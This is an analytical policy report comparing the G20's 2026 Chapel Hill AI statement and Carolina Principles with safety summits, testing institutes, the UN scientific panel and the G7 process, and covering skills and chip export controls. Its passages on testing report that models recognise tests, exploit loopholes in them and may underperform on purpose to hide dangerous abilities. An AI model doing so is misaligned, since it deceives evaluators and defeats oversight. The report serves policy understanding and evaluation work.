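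Ministers did not ask governments, in any of the 24 clauses, to estimate the harm from adopting a technology too early. They may have assumed that regulators do this anyway. The omission matters more for technologies that could cause rare but very large accidents, because officials may have no past cases to count. They can often estimate what a delayed diagnostic tool would have achieved. A cost-benefit assessment could then favour speed simply because officials have better data on the harm from delay.

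### What Kratsios said, what ministers agreed and what the press reported

Before the meeting, Bloomberg reported that the Carolina Principles would commit governments to avoid creating new AI regulatory bodies, and Kratsios reposted the report on social media. A White House official told Reuters that the United States would press members not to set up new regulatory organisations, according to Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026).

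In his opening speech on 1 September, Kratsios put it more mildly, saying that countries signing up would "reserve new regulation for novel considerations". According to Gökkoyun, Kratsios also said that adopting the principles did not mean harmonising legal systems or standardising regulatory institutions.

The final wording is milder still. Ministers wrote "focus" where Kratsios had said "reserve", which leaves room for some new regulation of problems that aren't novel. Their wording also covers problems that existing law does not "adequately" address, a lower threshold than having no relevant law at all. The statement's summary of the principles leaves out "adequately", so the two agreed documents differ slightly on when a new rule is justified.

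Some press reports described a tougher agreement than this. The Star reported that the Carolina Principles call on members to "avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI governance", but neither document contains those words or any equivalent. The closest passage, on applying existing sector rules, does imply a preference for existing agencies. The text would still allow a government to create a new agency to enforce a new rule that filled a gap.

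TechRepublic reported that members had backed rules "focused on demonstrated harms rather than hypothetical risks", but the documents do not contain this either. The phrase closely resembles Huang's advice to governments at the meeting to "regulate practical and actual harm, and not regulate theoretical and hypothetical harm". Ministers asked for regulatory pathways to be "evidence-based", which opponents of precautionary rules might cite. But they also endorsed "risk-based approaches" where appropriate, and a risk is a harm that may not have happened yet.

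MeriTalk was more accurate, reporting that members favoured flexible, risk-based regulation and existing sector rules "rather than creating new requirements". This slightly overstates their position, because the Carolina Principles allow new requirements where there are gaps.

It is unclear how the stronger version spread. The Americans may have wanted a clause on new regulatory bodies and failed to get it, or Bloomberg may have described an earlier draft. Kratsios said the G20's Innovation Working Group had finished the Carolina Principles within a few months, so officials had probably settled the wording before their ministers arrived. Reporters could not easily check the wording at first, because Kratsios did not give them a copy when he told them on the first afternoon that China had signed.

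A ban on new regulators would also have been awkward for the United States. Curi reports that the administration was still debating a FINRA-like regulator for AI at home and had finalised, but not published, a framework for reviewing some frontier models before deployment.

The difference matters because a non-binding text has influence mainly when people cite it. A minister who opposes a new AI agency can fairly cite the Carolina Principles in favour of trying existing regulators first, but would be wrong to claim that the G20 has agreed not to create such agencies.

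### Sovereignty, freedoms and a "human-centric" approach

Both documents contain the same sentence asking members to "develop their own policies and preserve national sovereignty" in governing emerging technologies. The United States clearly wanted such language. The working group's mandate already referred to "sovereign policy frameworks", and in February Kratsios spoke at India's AI summit about rejecting global governance in favour of "real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

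The same sentence on sovereignty can also protect governments that want stricter rules. Under it, the European Union can keep its AI legislation, and other countries can introduce compulsory testing. The hosts could press others to regulate lightly, but they had agreed a text that leaves the decision to each government.

The sentence ends with "while allowing for engagement in international discussions", which leaves room for China. China's vice commerce minister told the meeting that his country wanted a global governance framework with broad support, with the United Nations as the main channel for setting the relevant standards. Yicai does not say whether China asked for the phrase.

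Accounts of the meeting also do not identify who sought the references to "fundamental freedoms", "risk-based" approaches and "human-centric" innovation. South Africa's 2025 text also used "risk-based" and "human-centric", so ministers may simply have kept familiar G20 vocabulary.

The statement introducing the Carolina Principles uses "human-centric" three times and "risk-based" once. The Principles themselves, which are due to go to leaders for adoption, use neither term. Of these qualifications, they include only the reference to fundamental freedoms.

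### "Safety", "secure" and "trustworthy"

Canada's government said before the meeting that its delegation would argue for balancing innovation with "public trust and safety". The Carolina Principles say governments should build public trust to encourage adoption, but they do not mention safety. The counts below exclude related words such as "securely", "security" and "trust".

| Word | Statement | What it describes there | Carolina Principles | What it describes there |
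|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1 | Data that AI could help trading partners compare | 0 | – |
| Secure | 11 | AI in public services (4); technology in general and its testing (3); digital infrastructure (2); AI models (2) | 3 | Deployment and adoption (2); infrastructure (1) |
| Trustworthy | 9 | AI in public services (5); technology in general (2); AI models (2) | 3 | Deployment and adoption (2); infrastructure (1) |

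The single use of "safety" refers to product safety, not AI safety. Ministers were discussing how AI could reduce duplicate testing in international trade, for instance by comparing two countries' safety data on the same product.

"Secure" and "trustworthy" are much more common, and the statement usually pairs them, but ministers defined neither. "Secure" could refer to any part of model security, from preventing theft to preventing attacks on others. These need different precautions, so officials who accepted the word may disagree about which ones they have promised.

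Ministers applied the words "secure" and "trustworthy" to AI models only in the pillar on standards. There they wrote that "market competition alongside standards" can help produce such models, and that consumers will decide which models best meet their needs. Consumers can judge whether a model is useful or unreliable in daily work, but they are less able to judge whether someone could steal it or use it to attack a third party. The people harmed may not be customers.

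A word count is a crude measure, since a text can call for protections without using the word "safety". Ministers wanted risk management in sandboxes, for example, and protection from risks more generally. A government that wants to raise safety in the G20 can still cite the 2019 AI Principles, but the new texts contain little about how to test whether a system is safe.

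## What do safety-focused forums do that a G20 ministerial does not?

Ministers at Chapel Hill agreed on how governments should make policy for new technologies, but they did not ask anyone to test AI models or review the evidence on what they can do. Since 2023 governments have created several other bodies at least partly to do that work. Some consist of scientists and engineers who have a good deal of independence. Others are diplomatic meetings that were much like the G20 from the start and have become more like it.

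### The AI summits, from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China and India, signed the Bletchley Declaration. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, quote the signatories' view that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI", including misuse, loss of control and cyberattacks. The agenda was not purely technical, since the declaration also mentioned human rights, fairness and privacy.

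The Bletchley declaration, like a G20 text, was not binding. But governments at the summit also commissioned a scientific report on the risks of AI, and a smaller group, without China, agreed with leading AI companies that governments should help test new models before release. Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes at about the same time.

South Korea and Britain ran the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, and put innovation and inclusion on the agenda alongside safety. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to connect their safety institutes. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed a longer statement that included a plan to work out thresholds for severe risks. China took part but did not sign.

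The most specific promises in Seoul came from 16 companies. Each promised to publish a safety framework explaining when it would treat a risk as intolerable and how it would keep its models' risks below that threshold. If it couldn't do so, it would not develop or deploy the model. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Most declarations get less follow-through, but a company that sets its own threshold can choose one it never expects to reach.

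France called the third summit, in Paris in February 2025, the AI Action Summit. About 60 countries and organisations, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. JD Vance, the US vice president, warned the summit against excessive regulation. The British government said the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal seriously enough with national security, so it is misleading to describe both refusals as a retreat from safety.

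India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, notes that it was the first of the series in the global South and gives "a $200 billion boost" as much prominence as the declaration. No major AI power stayed out this time, and ThePrint (2026) lists the United States, Britain, China and Russia among the signatories.

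Sources differ on the number of signatories. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports 86 countries and two international organisations, which probably explains the "88 countries" in the headline of Bhavsar (2026), in *AI Impact Summit 2026*. Vikaspedia, an Indian government information site, gives a later total of 91 countries and organisations.

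Governments had little reason to refuse to sign the declaration. Daily Sabah found no concrete commitments in it, only references to voluntary initiatives such as one to pool research capabilities. Bhavsar lists its themes as wider access to AI resources, secure and trusted systems, economic growth, science, social empowerment and human capital. Signatories also stressed respect for national sovereignty, according to Vikaspedia. Six months later, ministers at Chapel Hill used many of the same words, including "secure" and "trustworthy".

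The day before the declaration came out, India's information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters that "we are just trying to maximize the number" of signatories, as Common Dreams reports. A host with that aim has a reason to remove any sentence a government might dislike. The consensus rule puts similar pressure on a G20 chair, but a summit host can publish a declaration with whichever governments will sign it, as France did without the United States and Britain.

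Switzerland is due to host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. The series has no permanent secretariat, and nobody is responsible for checking at each summit how governments followed up on the previous one.

### How the testing institutes work together

The network of AI safety institutes that grew out of the Seoul summit is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that omits the word "safety". Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They set it up in November 2024 and renamed it after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

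Eight of the network's ten members are also in the G20. China, India, Brazil and Russia are not in the network, so it includes far fewer of the governments that matter for AI than the G20 does. Ten members with broadly similar institutes can agree on technical methods more easily, but they can't speak for countries outside the network whose companies also build powerful models.

Each institute does most of its testing at home. For example, the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced agreements in May 2026 to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report these agreements in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a briefing for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank.

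The network's main contribution is to make results from different institutes comparable. Suppose two institutes ask the same model to break into a practice computer system, but one gives it a single attempt while the other gives it 50 attempts and better tools. They could report very different success rates without either making a mistake. A government reading both results would not know whether the higher rate meant the model was dangerous or only reflected the extra attempts and better tools.

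Members began with automated evaluations, in which software puts questions to a model and scores the answers. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, announced the practices members had agreed on and the questions that remained open. The members have since completed a first guidance document for outside evaluators, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

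The guidance starts with the purpose of a test, since evaluators need to know what they are trying to find out before they choose a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). It then covers the settings under which a model produces its answers and the criteria for scoring them, because a difference in either can spoil a comparison. It also covers "capability elicitation", which means working to get a model's best performance. Evaluators who skip this step may wrongly conclude that a model lacks an ability. Other parts deal with record-keeping and common faults in running tests.

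Three institutes have published papers on harder questions about testing. Singapore's institute examined how to test a whole AI system, including its tools and users, and not just the model. Canada's institute argued for being open about test methods but keeping some of the contents secret, such as questions on biological weapons, because they could help an attacker or end up in a model's training data. France's institute advised evaluators with limited resources to ask first which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision.

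### A joint test in ten languages

Members have also tested models together. In 2025 Singapore's institute led a test of whether models' safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. The teams tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Japanese, Kiswahili, Malay, Telugu and Farsi. They prepared more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

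The teams gave the prompts to the models and judged whether the answers were acceptable. A language model did some of the judging, which is fast and cheap, and people also reviewed answers. This let the teams examine both the safeguards and the automated judge.

The strength of the safeguards varied between languages and types of harm, and so did the reliability of the automated judge, which the teams compared with human reviewers. An institute that relied on the automated judge alone could therefore report that a model was safe in a language in which the judge was missing bad answers. The teams concluded that future exercises needed translations that fit the local culture, more testing of the instructions given to the automated judge, and clearer guidelines for the human reviewers.

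The exercise tested two open-weight models, which can't represent all frontier models, and developers may replace a model within months of a test. Translated prompts can also miss harms specific to a place. The institutes learned more about how to test than about whether any particular model was safe.

Still, ministers at Chapel Hill presumably had this kind of work in mind when they encouraged "measurement science for AI". They could fund more of it, but neither ministers at a two-day meeting nor officials negotiating a text by consensus could do it.

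### Who writes the International AI Safety Report?

The scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley now comes out every year. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of deep learning, chairs it. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl led the team of more than 30 people who wrote the second edition, published in February 2026.

More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China and the European Union, nominated experts to an advisory panel that commented on a draft. AI companies and civil society groups also commented. The writers had full discretion over the content, so a government's nominee could object to a sentence but not stop it, whereas any delegation in a G20 negotiation can hold a sentence up.

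Because of this independence, no government has to accept the report's findings. The United States is not listed among the panel's nominating countries, and Bengio confirmed that it had declined to back the 2026 edition. Britain's institute provides much of the secretariat, so the report depends partly on the British government's continued support.

Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI capabilities were still improving quickly but unevenly. The best systems could answer expert-level science questions but miscount the objects in a picture. Several companies had released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Security analyses by AI companies showed that criminals and groups linked to states were using AI in real cyberattacks.

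For the testing institutes, the most troubling finding in the International AI Safety Report is that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. The safety report recommends no policies, but it describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait may leave people unprotected.

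An annual report also goes out of date quickly. In February the report estimated that AI agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. A study that United Nations experts cited in July found that the length of certain software tasks AI could complete had been doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, an estimate would be three to eight times too low after a year.

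### The UN panel and its warning

The UN General Assembly created a second scientific body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two can share a nationality, and the United States and China each have two. The panel covers opportunities as well as risks, but not military AI. It reviews existing research and does not test models.

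Governments created the United Nations' artificial intelligence panel by consensus but voted on its members. The UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records 117 votes in favour, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Ukraine said it had serious reservations about the Russian expert. The American delegate called the panel and the related Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Britain voted in favour but urged the panel's members to publish their rules for using evidence and handling disagreements.

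Bengio chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. When they released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, Bengio said that AI capabilities were "outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt" (United Nations, 2026). He added that scientists could not currently guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or when used maliciously. He gave this warning two months before the light-touch message at Chapel Hill.

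In the report itself, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) gives detailed reasons why governments struggle to measure AI:

- Developers know far more than anyone else about their systems and largely design the safety tests that they have to pass. Government experts mostly see the data that developers choose to share.
- Models can memorise the answers to public tests. They also outgrow the tests, as on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, where the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%.
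- A model that recognises a test may do badly on purpose, hiding a dangerous ability.
- Agents carry out long tasks with little supervision, and several of them together can behave in ways that tests of a single agent would miss.

The panel also described partial remedies, all with drawbacks. Evaluators can replace quizzes with realistic tasks, study a model's internal workings, or monitor how people use it after release. Realistic tasks are expensive to build, and outsiders can't study a closed model's internals unless its developer gives them deep access.

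Most governments, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. This strengthens the objection that the Carolina Principles rely on existing regulators who are poorly equipped for the job. The panel suggested that countries build national or regional safety institutes and lend technical staff to regulators. It also noted that models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data, which fits the variation in Singapore's joint test.

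The panel and the International AI Safety Report both described a dilemma over timing, in which governments that wait for clear evidence may miss their chance to act. A regulator could reasonably weigh that danger against the drawbacks of late adoption, which ministers at Chapel Hill stressed.

Participants in a July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised thought the two scientific reports had helped different forums agree on a list of risks. That is useful, but the agreement between the reports is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two groups share people and review much of the same research. Bengio chairs both, and two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany, are senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report. The panel's report is also preliminary, and no member has to endorse every point in it. The next one should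 appear in time for a meeting in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

### A dialogue that any UN member can join

That meeting is the second Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created in the same resolution as the panel. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first international AI forum in which all 193 UN members took part, but the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page lists delegations from 163 countries. Even so, many more governments participated than in the G20 or any AI summit. More than 1,000 organisations from business, research and civil society also sent representatives, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

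In 2026 the Dialogue's two co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary on their own authority, much as a G20 presidency does with a chair's statement. The Dialogue does not negotiate a declaration. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), lists the areas where the co-chairs saw views converging: AI's promise for development, the divide in computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation. The list omits frontier-model testing, although "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI was one of the meeting's four themes.

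The consultations before the meeting suggest why. Tanner and colleagues report that, in more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Many governments have no frontier developers to oversee and worry more about being left without the technology. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) also presents the meeting largely as a discussion of the gap between the AI superpowers and everyone else.

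The United States objected to the Dialogue but sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. Before the next session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, the new co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea must consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities. Such understandings would be closer to a negotiated text and probably harder to produce.

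### The G7's questionnaire for AI companies

The Group of Seven (G7) consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the European Union also taking part. Under Japan's presidency in 2023, it launched the Hiroshima AI Process and agreed guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. Under the code, these organisations should test for risks before and after release, protect model weights, report what their systems can and can't do, and share information about incidents.

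The Hiroshima process differs most from the G20's work in what companies are asked to do after they sign up. Since 2025, companies have been able to answer a detailed OECD questionnaire about how they follow the code, including how they identify and manage risks, who inside the company is responsible, and how they help people recognise AI-generated content. The OECD publishes the answers, so customers, journalists and rival companies can compare them.

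The OECD does not verify the answers, and companies can decline to take part. A company may describe thorough testing without showing that the testing has ever stopped a release. But a public answer gives outsiders a specific claim to challenge later. Ministers at Chapel Hill did not ask companies or themselves for anything comparable.

The process is still running but gets little political attention. Officials updated the questionnaire in May 2026, when G7 digital ministers met. According to Tanner and colleagues, the update added data sources and efforts to get companies to use the OECD's existing categories for AI incidents. G7 leaders did not mention the process in the texts from their June summit in Évian, France. They did discuss incident sharing, supply chains and AI infrastructure, and agreed on commitments to protect children. The heads of several AI companies joined them for lunch.

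### How the forums compare

The table applies the four tests introduced earlier: each body's mandate, who takes part, what it produces and whether anyone checks what happens next.

| Body | Mandate | Who takes part | What they produce | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G20 innovation ministerial | Growth and innovation through new technologies | Technology and trade ministers from the G20 and guest countries | An agreed statement and the Carolina Principles | Nobody has the job |
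| AI summits | The host decides: safety in 2023, development and growth in 2026 | Leaders, ministers and company heads | Declarations, and company promises in Seoul | Nobody has the job, though researchers track company frameworks |
| Testing network | Better methods for evaluating advanced AI | Specialists from ten members' institutes | Guidance on testing, and joint tests | Members can compare methods and results |
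| International AI Safety Report | Evidence on emerging risks from general-purpose AI | Independent writers, with advisers whom governments nominate | An annual scientific review | Outside experts review drafts |
| UN scientific panel | Evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, except military uses | 40 experts in a personal capacity | An annual report and shorter briefs | The General Assembly can question the co-chairs up to twice a year |
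| UN Global Dialogue | Cooperation on governing AI, except military uses | Any UN member, companies, researchers and civil society | A co-chairs' summary | Nobody has the job |
| Hiroshima process | Responsible conduct by developers of advanced AI | G7 governments, the OECD and volunteer companies | A code of conduct and published company answers | Readers can compare answers, but the OECD does not verify them |

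The biggest difference in the table is between groups of experts and governments. The testing network and the two scientific bodies produce evidence and methods. Governments at the summits and the Dialogue mostly produce texts, as the G20 does, and are no better than G20 ministers at arranging for someone to check on them. A minister would learn little from either the New Delhi Declaration or the Chapel Hill statement about whether a new model could break into a power company's network.

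None of these bodies can order a company to do anything, so being safety-focused does not make them stricter. The institutes usually rely on voluntary access, the scientists can't make policy recommendations, and the G7's code has no penalties. International bodies mostly provide information and methods to national governments and the European Union, which have legal powers over AI companies.

### How the safety forums moved towards growth

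The summits' names broadly reflect the shift, from "Safety" at Bletchley to "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in New Delhi. Hosts wanted more countries and companies to come, and both were interested in investment. In his foreword to the International AI Safety Report, India's minister Vaishnaw wrote that safety for the global South is closely tied to inclusion, fair access to computing and the readiness of institutions. On that view, the newer topics broaden the idea of safety. They also leave less time for frontier risks at a meeting of only a few days.

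While the diplomatic meetings became broader, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, one of the main scientific reviews, to concentrate on emerging risks. They dropped bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, partly because the UN panel would cover wider ground.

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, with what BABL AI's *International AI Safety Coalition Renames Itself to Emphasize AI Evaluation Science* calls a sharper focus on national security. The government narrowed the institute's mandate, saying it would not work on bias or free speech, but testing AI for dangerous abilities remained central to its work.

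In the United States the new emphasis is more commercial. The AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of outside organisations that supports NIST's work, became the NIST AI Consortium in May 2026. ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) lists measurement, innovation and adoption as the group's new subjects, and the group's tasks include promoting American AI technology. An agency that tests and promotes a product has some reason to play down bad results. It may also get more cooperation from companies, and there is no public evidence that promotion has distorted NIST's tests.

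CAISI signed its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI almost a year after dropping "safety" from its name, so a new name does not show that an institute has stopped testing. A more serious question is whether CAISI will keep its role. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets developers voluntarily give the government access to certain frontier models up to 30 days before release. The order puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and reduces NIST to a consultative role. Tanner and colleagues found no stated purpose for the early access beyond deciding which models the order covers, and could not tell whether CAISI would get to test the models during those 30 days.

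## Where are skills, investment, supply chains and standards for AI discussed?

Pillars 3 to 6 of the Chapel Hill statement cover training, intellectual property, technical standards, and investment in supply chains. Governments also discuss all of these in other bodies, most of which have some power that the G20 lacks.

| Topic | Other main bodies | What they can do that the G20 cannot |
|---|---|---|
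| Skills and jobs | International Labour Organization (ILO), OECD | Adopt labour treaties; test adults' skills in many countries with the same questions |
| Investment and supply chains | World Trade Organization (WTO), Pax Silica (a US-led group) | Rule on trade disputes; plan the protection of sensitive technology without China |
| Intellectual property | World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), WTO | Run copyright and patent treaties; hear complaints about national laws |
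| Standards | International Organization for Standardization (ISO), International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | Write technical specifications that companies and regulators can use directly |

Three of these economic topics overlap with concerns about harm from AI. Skills policy relates to job loss, supply chains to who gets powerful chips, and standards to how models are tested. At Chapel Hill, ministers mentioned the measurement of AI in half a sentence, referred to job loss only as "AI-driven transitions", and did not mention chips.

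### Nine objectives for AI skills

In pillar 3, the G20 ministers set out broad aims: retraining for adults, better routes into technical work, and AI education for young people and their teachers. The detail is in a separate document, the AI Prosperity Objectives, in which the G20 (2026) ministers said they would seek to:

1. develop qualifications and courses in useful AI skills, including with industry and universities;
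2. build AI literacy across the workforce, for example through internships and fellowships at AI companies;
3. invest in apprenticeships and on-the-job training;
4. give students access to powerful computers through industry-funded doctorates, internships and research posts;
5. support AI education suited to children's ages, and improve teachers' understanding of AI;
6. promote lifelong learning, including training that employers pay for;
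7. open more early-career routes into AI jobs;
8. encourage governments and companies to share information on how AI is changing occupations;
9. promote clear communication about the use of AI at work.

Most of the listed objectives concern education or training. The seventh offers workers something more concrete, because ministers suggested that training "may be tied to hiring commitments upon completion". The eighth could be the most useful to other governments because it could help them learn early which occupations are shrinking. But sharing this information is voluntary, and ministers did not choose a common format or an organisation to collect it.

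Ministers also set no target for any of the nine, such as a number of apprentices, a sum of money or a deadline. By contrast, G20 leaders set a target in 2014 for women's participation in the labour force.

### A pledge with a blank for the name

Companies, universities and research institutions are supposed to support the nine objectives by signing *The AI Prosperity Compact* from the U.S. Department of Commerce. Signatories pledge "to put workers at the heart of this AI-driven transformation", promise to invest in training "on a voluntary basis", and say they will seek to expand hiring.

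The Compact sets no minimum spending, number of trainees or deadline, and it does not require reporting. A company that already runs a training course could sign it without changing anything.

It is unclear whether anyone has signed the Compact. On the day of the meeting, its U.S. Department of Commerce web page showed the same blank line and no list of names. No signatory appears to have announced itself since, though an organisation could have signed without saying so. Ministers nevertheless wrote in the present tense that companies and institutions support the objectives through the Compact.

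A voluntary scheme can be more specific than this. In June, former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo and former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb launched RAISE US, a non-profit to help American workers move into new careers. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that it started with more than $500 million and programmes in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Bank of America. It may not work, but people can later ask these organisations what the money achieved, which they can't do when signatories are unnamed.

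### What if the jobs disappear?

Raimondo also said she was worried about unemployment high enough that it "could destabilize our country and our democracy". Ministers at Chapel Hill wrote about new skills, new roles and AI as a tool for "augmentation", meaning helping workers do more. The Compact acknowledges that AI "may contribute to evolving labor demands across sectors". None of the three texts mentions layoffs, unemployment or income for people between jobs.

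Company leaders at the meeting were optimistic. ABC11's *Policymakers, tech leaders discuss AI growth, workforce needs at G20 event* (2026) quotes Jensen Huang of Nvidia as saying AI was creating "hundreds of thousands" of jobs, from chip factories to data centres. Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted a boom in small businesses. Americans are less hopeful. In a May survey by Bentley University and Gallup, 79% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade and 6% expected it to increase them.

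Neither is good evidence of what will happen. The survey measured expectations, while Huang, who sells the chips that go into data centres, counted only the jobs gained. An accounts clerk who loses a job in one city gets little from a construction job in another. Retraining would help if the clerk could move into work that AI won't soon be able to do, but ministers did not discuss what to do if there is too little such work.

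The ILO can deal with this more directly. Governments, employers and unions negotiate its conventions, which are treaties binding on the countries that ratify them, and its experts review whether those countries comply. Its 1982 convention on dismissal requires employers planning job cuts for technological reasons to inform workers' representatives in good time and consult them on how to avoid or soften the losses. This is much stronger than the "clear communication" in the ninth objective. However, few G20 members have ratified the convention, and the United States is not among them, so it does not bind most of the G20.

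The OECD cannot bind anyone in this area either, but its survey of adult skills gives governments figures they can compare. Ministers could have asked both organisations to report on the nine objectives.

### Sharing data on what factories can make

In Pillar 6, on investment and supply chains, ministers sought better access to "relevant non-sensitive data on global production capacity", to be shared voluntarily. If governments knew how much of a component each country could make, they could see sooner that a fire at one plant would cause a shortage, and companies could look for another supplier.

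The G20 has done this for food. In 2011, after sharp rises in food prices, it set up the Agricultural Market Information System, through which the main producing and trading countries share data on wheat, maize, rice and soybeans. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization in Rome hosts the system's secretariat.

Data on advanced chips would be harder to collect. A handful of companies make most of these chips and treat their capacity as a commercial secret, and governments treat it as a strategic one. The word "non-sensitive" may therefore exclude the figures that would be most useful in a crisis. Ministers also did not assign anyone to collect the data.

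### Permits, technology transfer and data localisation

Ministers wanted public and private money to go into modern factories and a more diverse set of suppliers. They also committed to "identify and address" several barriers to investment.

**Permitting** means the approvals a company needs before building a factory, data centre or power line. Ministers objected to "overly burdensome" processes. ABC11 reports that data centres are dividing communities in North Carolina, including the area around Chapel Hill, with supporters pointing to growth and opponents to energy use and environmental damage. Tom Brown of Anthropic told the meeting that his company and the other major labs had signed a pledge to bring their own power supply. Some residents would rather rely on the permitting process than on that pledge. Ministers did not say how to distinguish needless delays from useful checks.

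A **technology transfer requirement** obliges a foreign company to hand over know-how, often to a local partner, in return for permission to do business. American governments have accused China of imposing such requirements for years. Ministers criticised only requirements that are "not on a voluntary basis", and China can accept that wording because it says foreign companies share technology with their Chinese partners by choice.

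**Data localisation** means requiring companies to keep data inside a country. China, India and Russia do this for some kinds of data. Ministers opposed only "unnecessary" mandates, so each country can say its own are necessary.

The WTO could in principle settle such arguments. When China joined in 2001, it promised not to make approval of foreign investment conditional on technology transfer, and other members can bring a case if they believe it has broken that promise. But the WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. A government that loses a case can now leave the dispute unresolved by appealing. The WTO still has rules that the G20 lacks, but it is less able to enforce them than it was.

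### US chip controls before and after Chapel Hill

The ministers' list of barriers does not include export controls. They wrote about "market access barriers", which keep foreign goods and companies out of a market, while export controls keep a country's own goods from leaving. Export controls can affect a company's supply of AI chips just as seriously as market access barriers.

The United States has expanded its export controls on advanced chips since October 2022. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes the aim as limiting Chinese companies' access to the computing power for frontier models, for both military and civilian purposes. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, confirmed that sellers need a licence to supply the most advanced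 chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if the buyer is a subsidiary elsewhere. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Trump administration officials disputed whether the loophole had ever existed.

The controls stayed in place during the Chapel Hill meeting, which Commerce co-hosted, and the department tightened them 11 weeks later. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, exporters also need a licence for chips they know will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. This covers remote access, in which a Chinese company rents chips abroad without importing them. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) also emphasises the closer scrutiny of sales to such third-party data centres.

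The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million on the department's scale, in one data centre or several linked ones. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design. Leading developers use tens of thousands of chips or more to train a frontier model. Existing data centres above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. Brazil and Indonesia are G20 members. The rule exempts qualifying buyers whose parent company is headquartered in the United States, as long as the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud company may therefore find it easier than a Brazilian one to expand in Brazil. The rule fits poorly with pillar 6, in which ministers wanted "resilient and diversified supply chains", and with Huang's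 advice at Chapel Hill that "every single country needs to build infrastructure" for AI.

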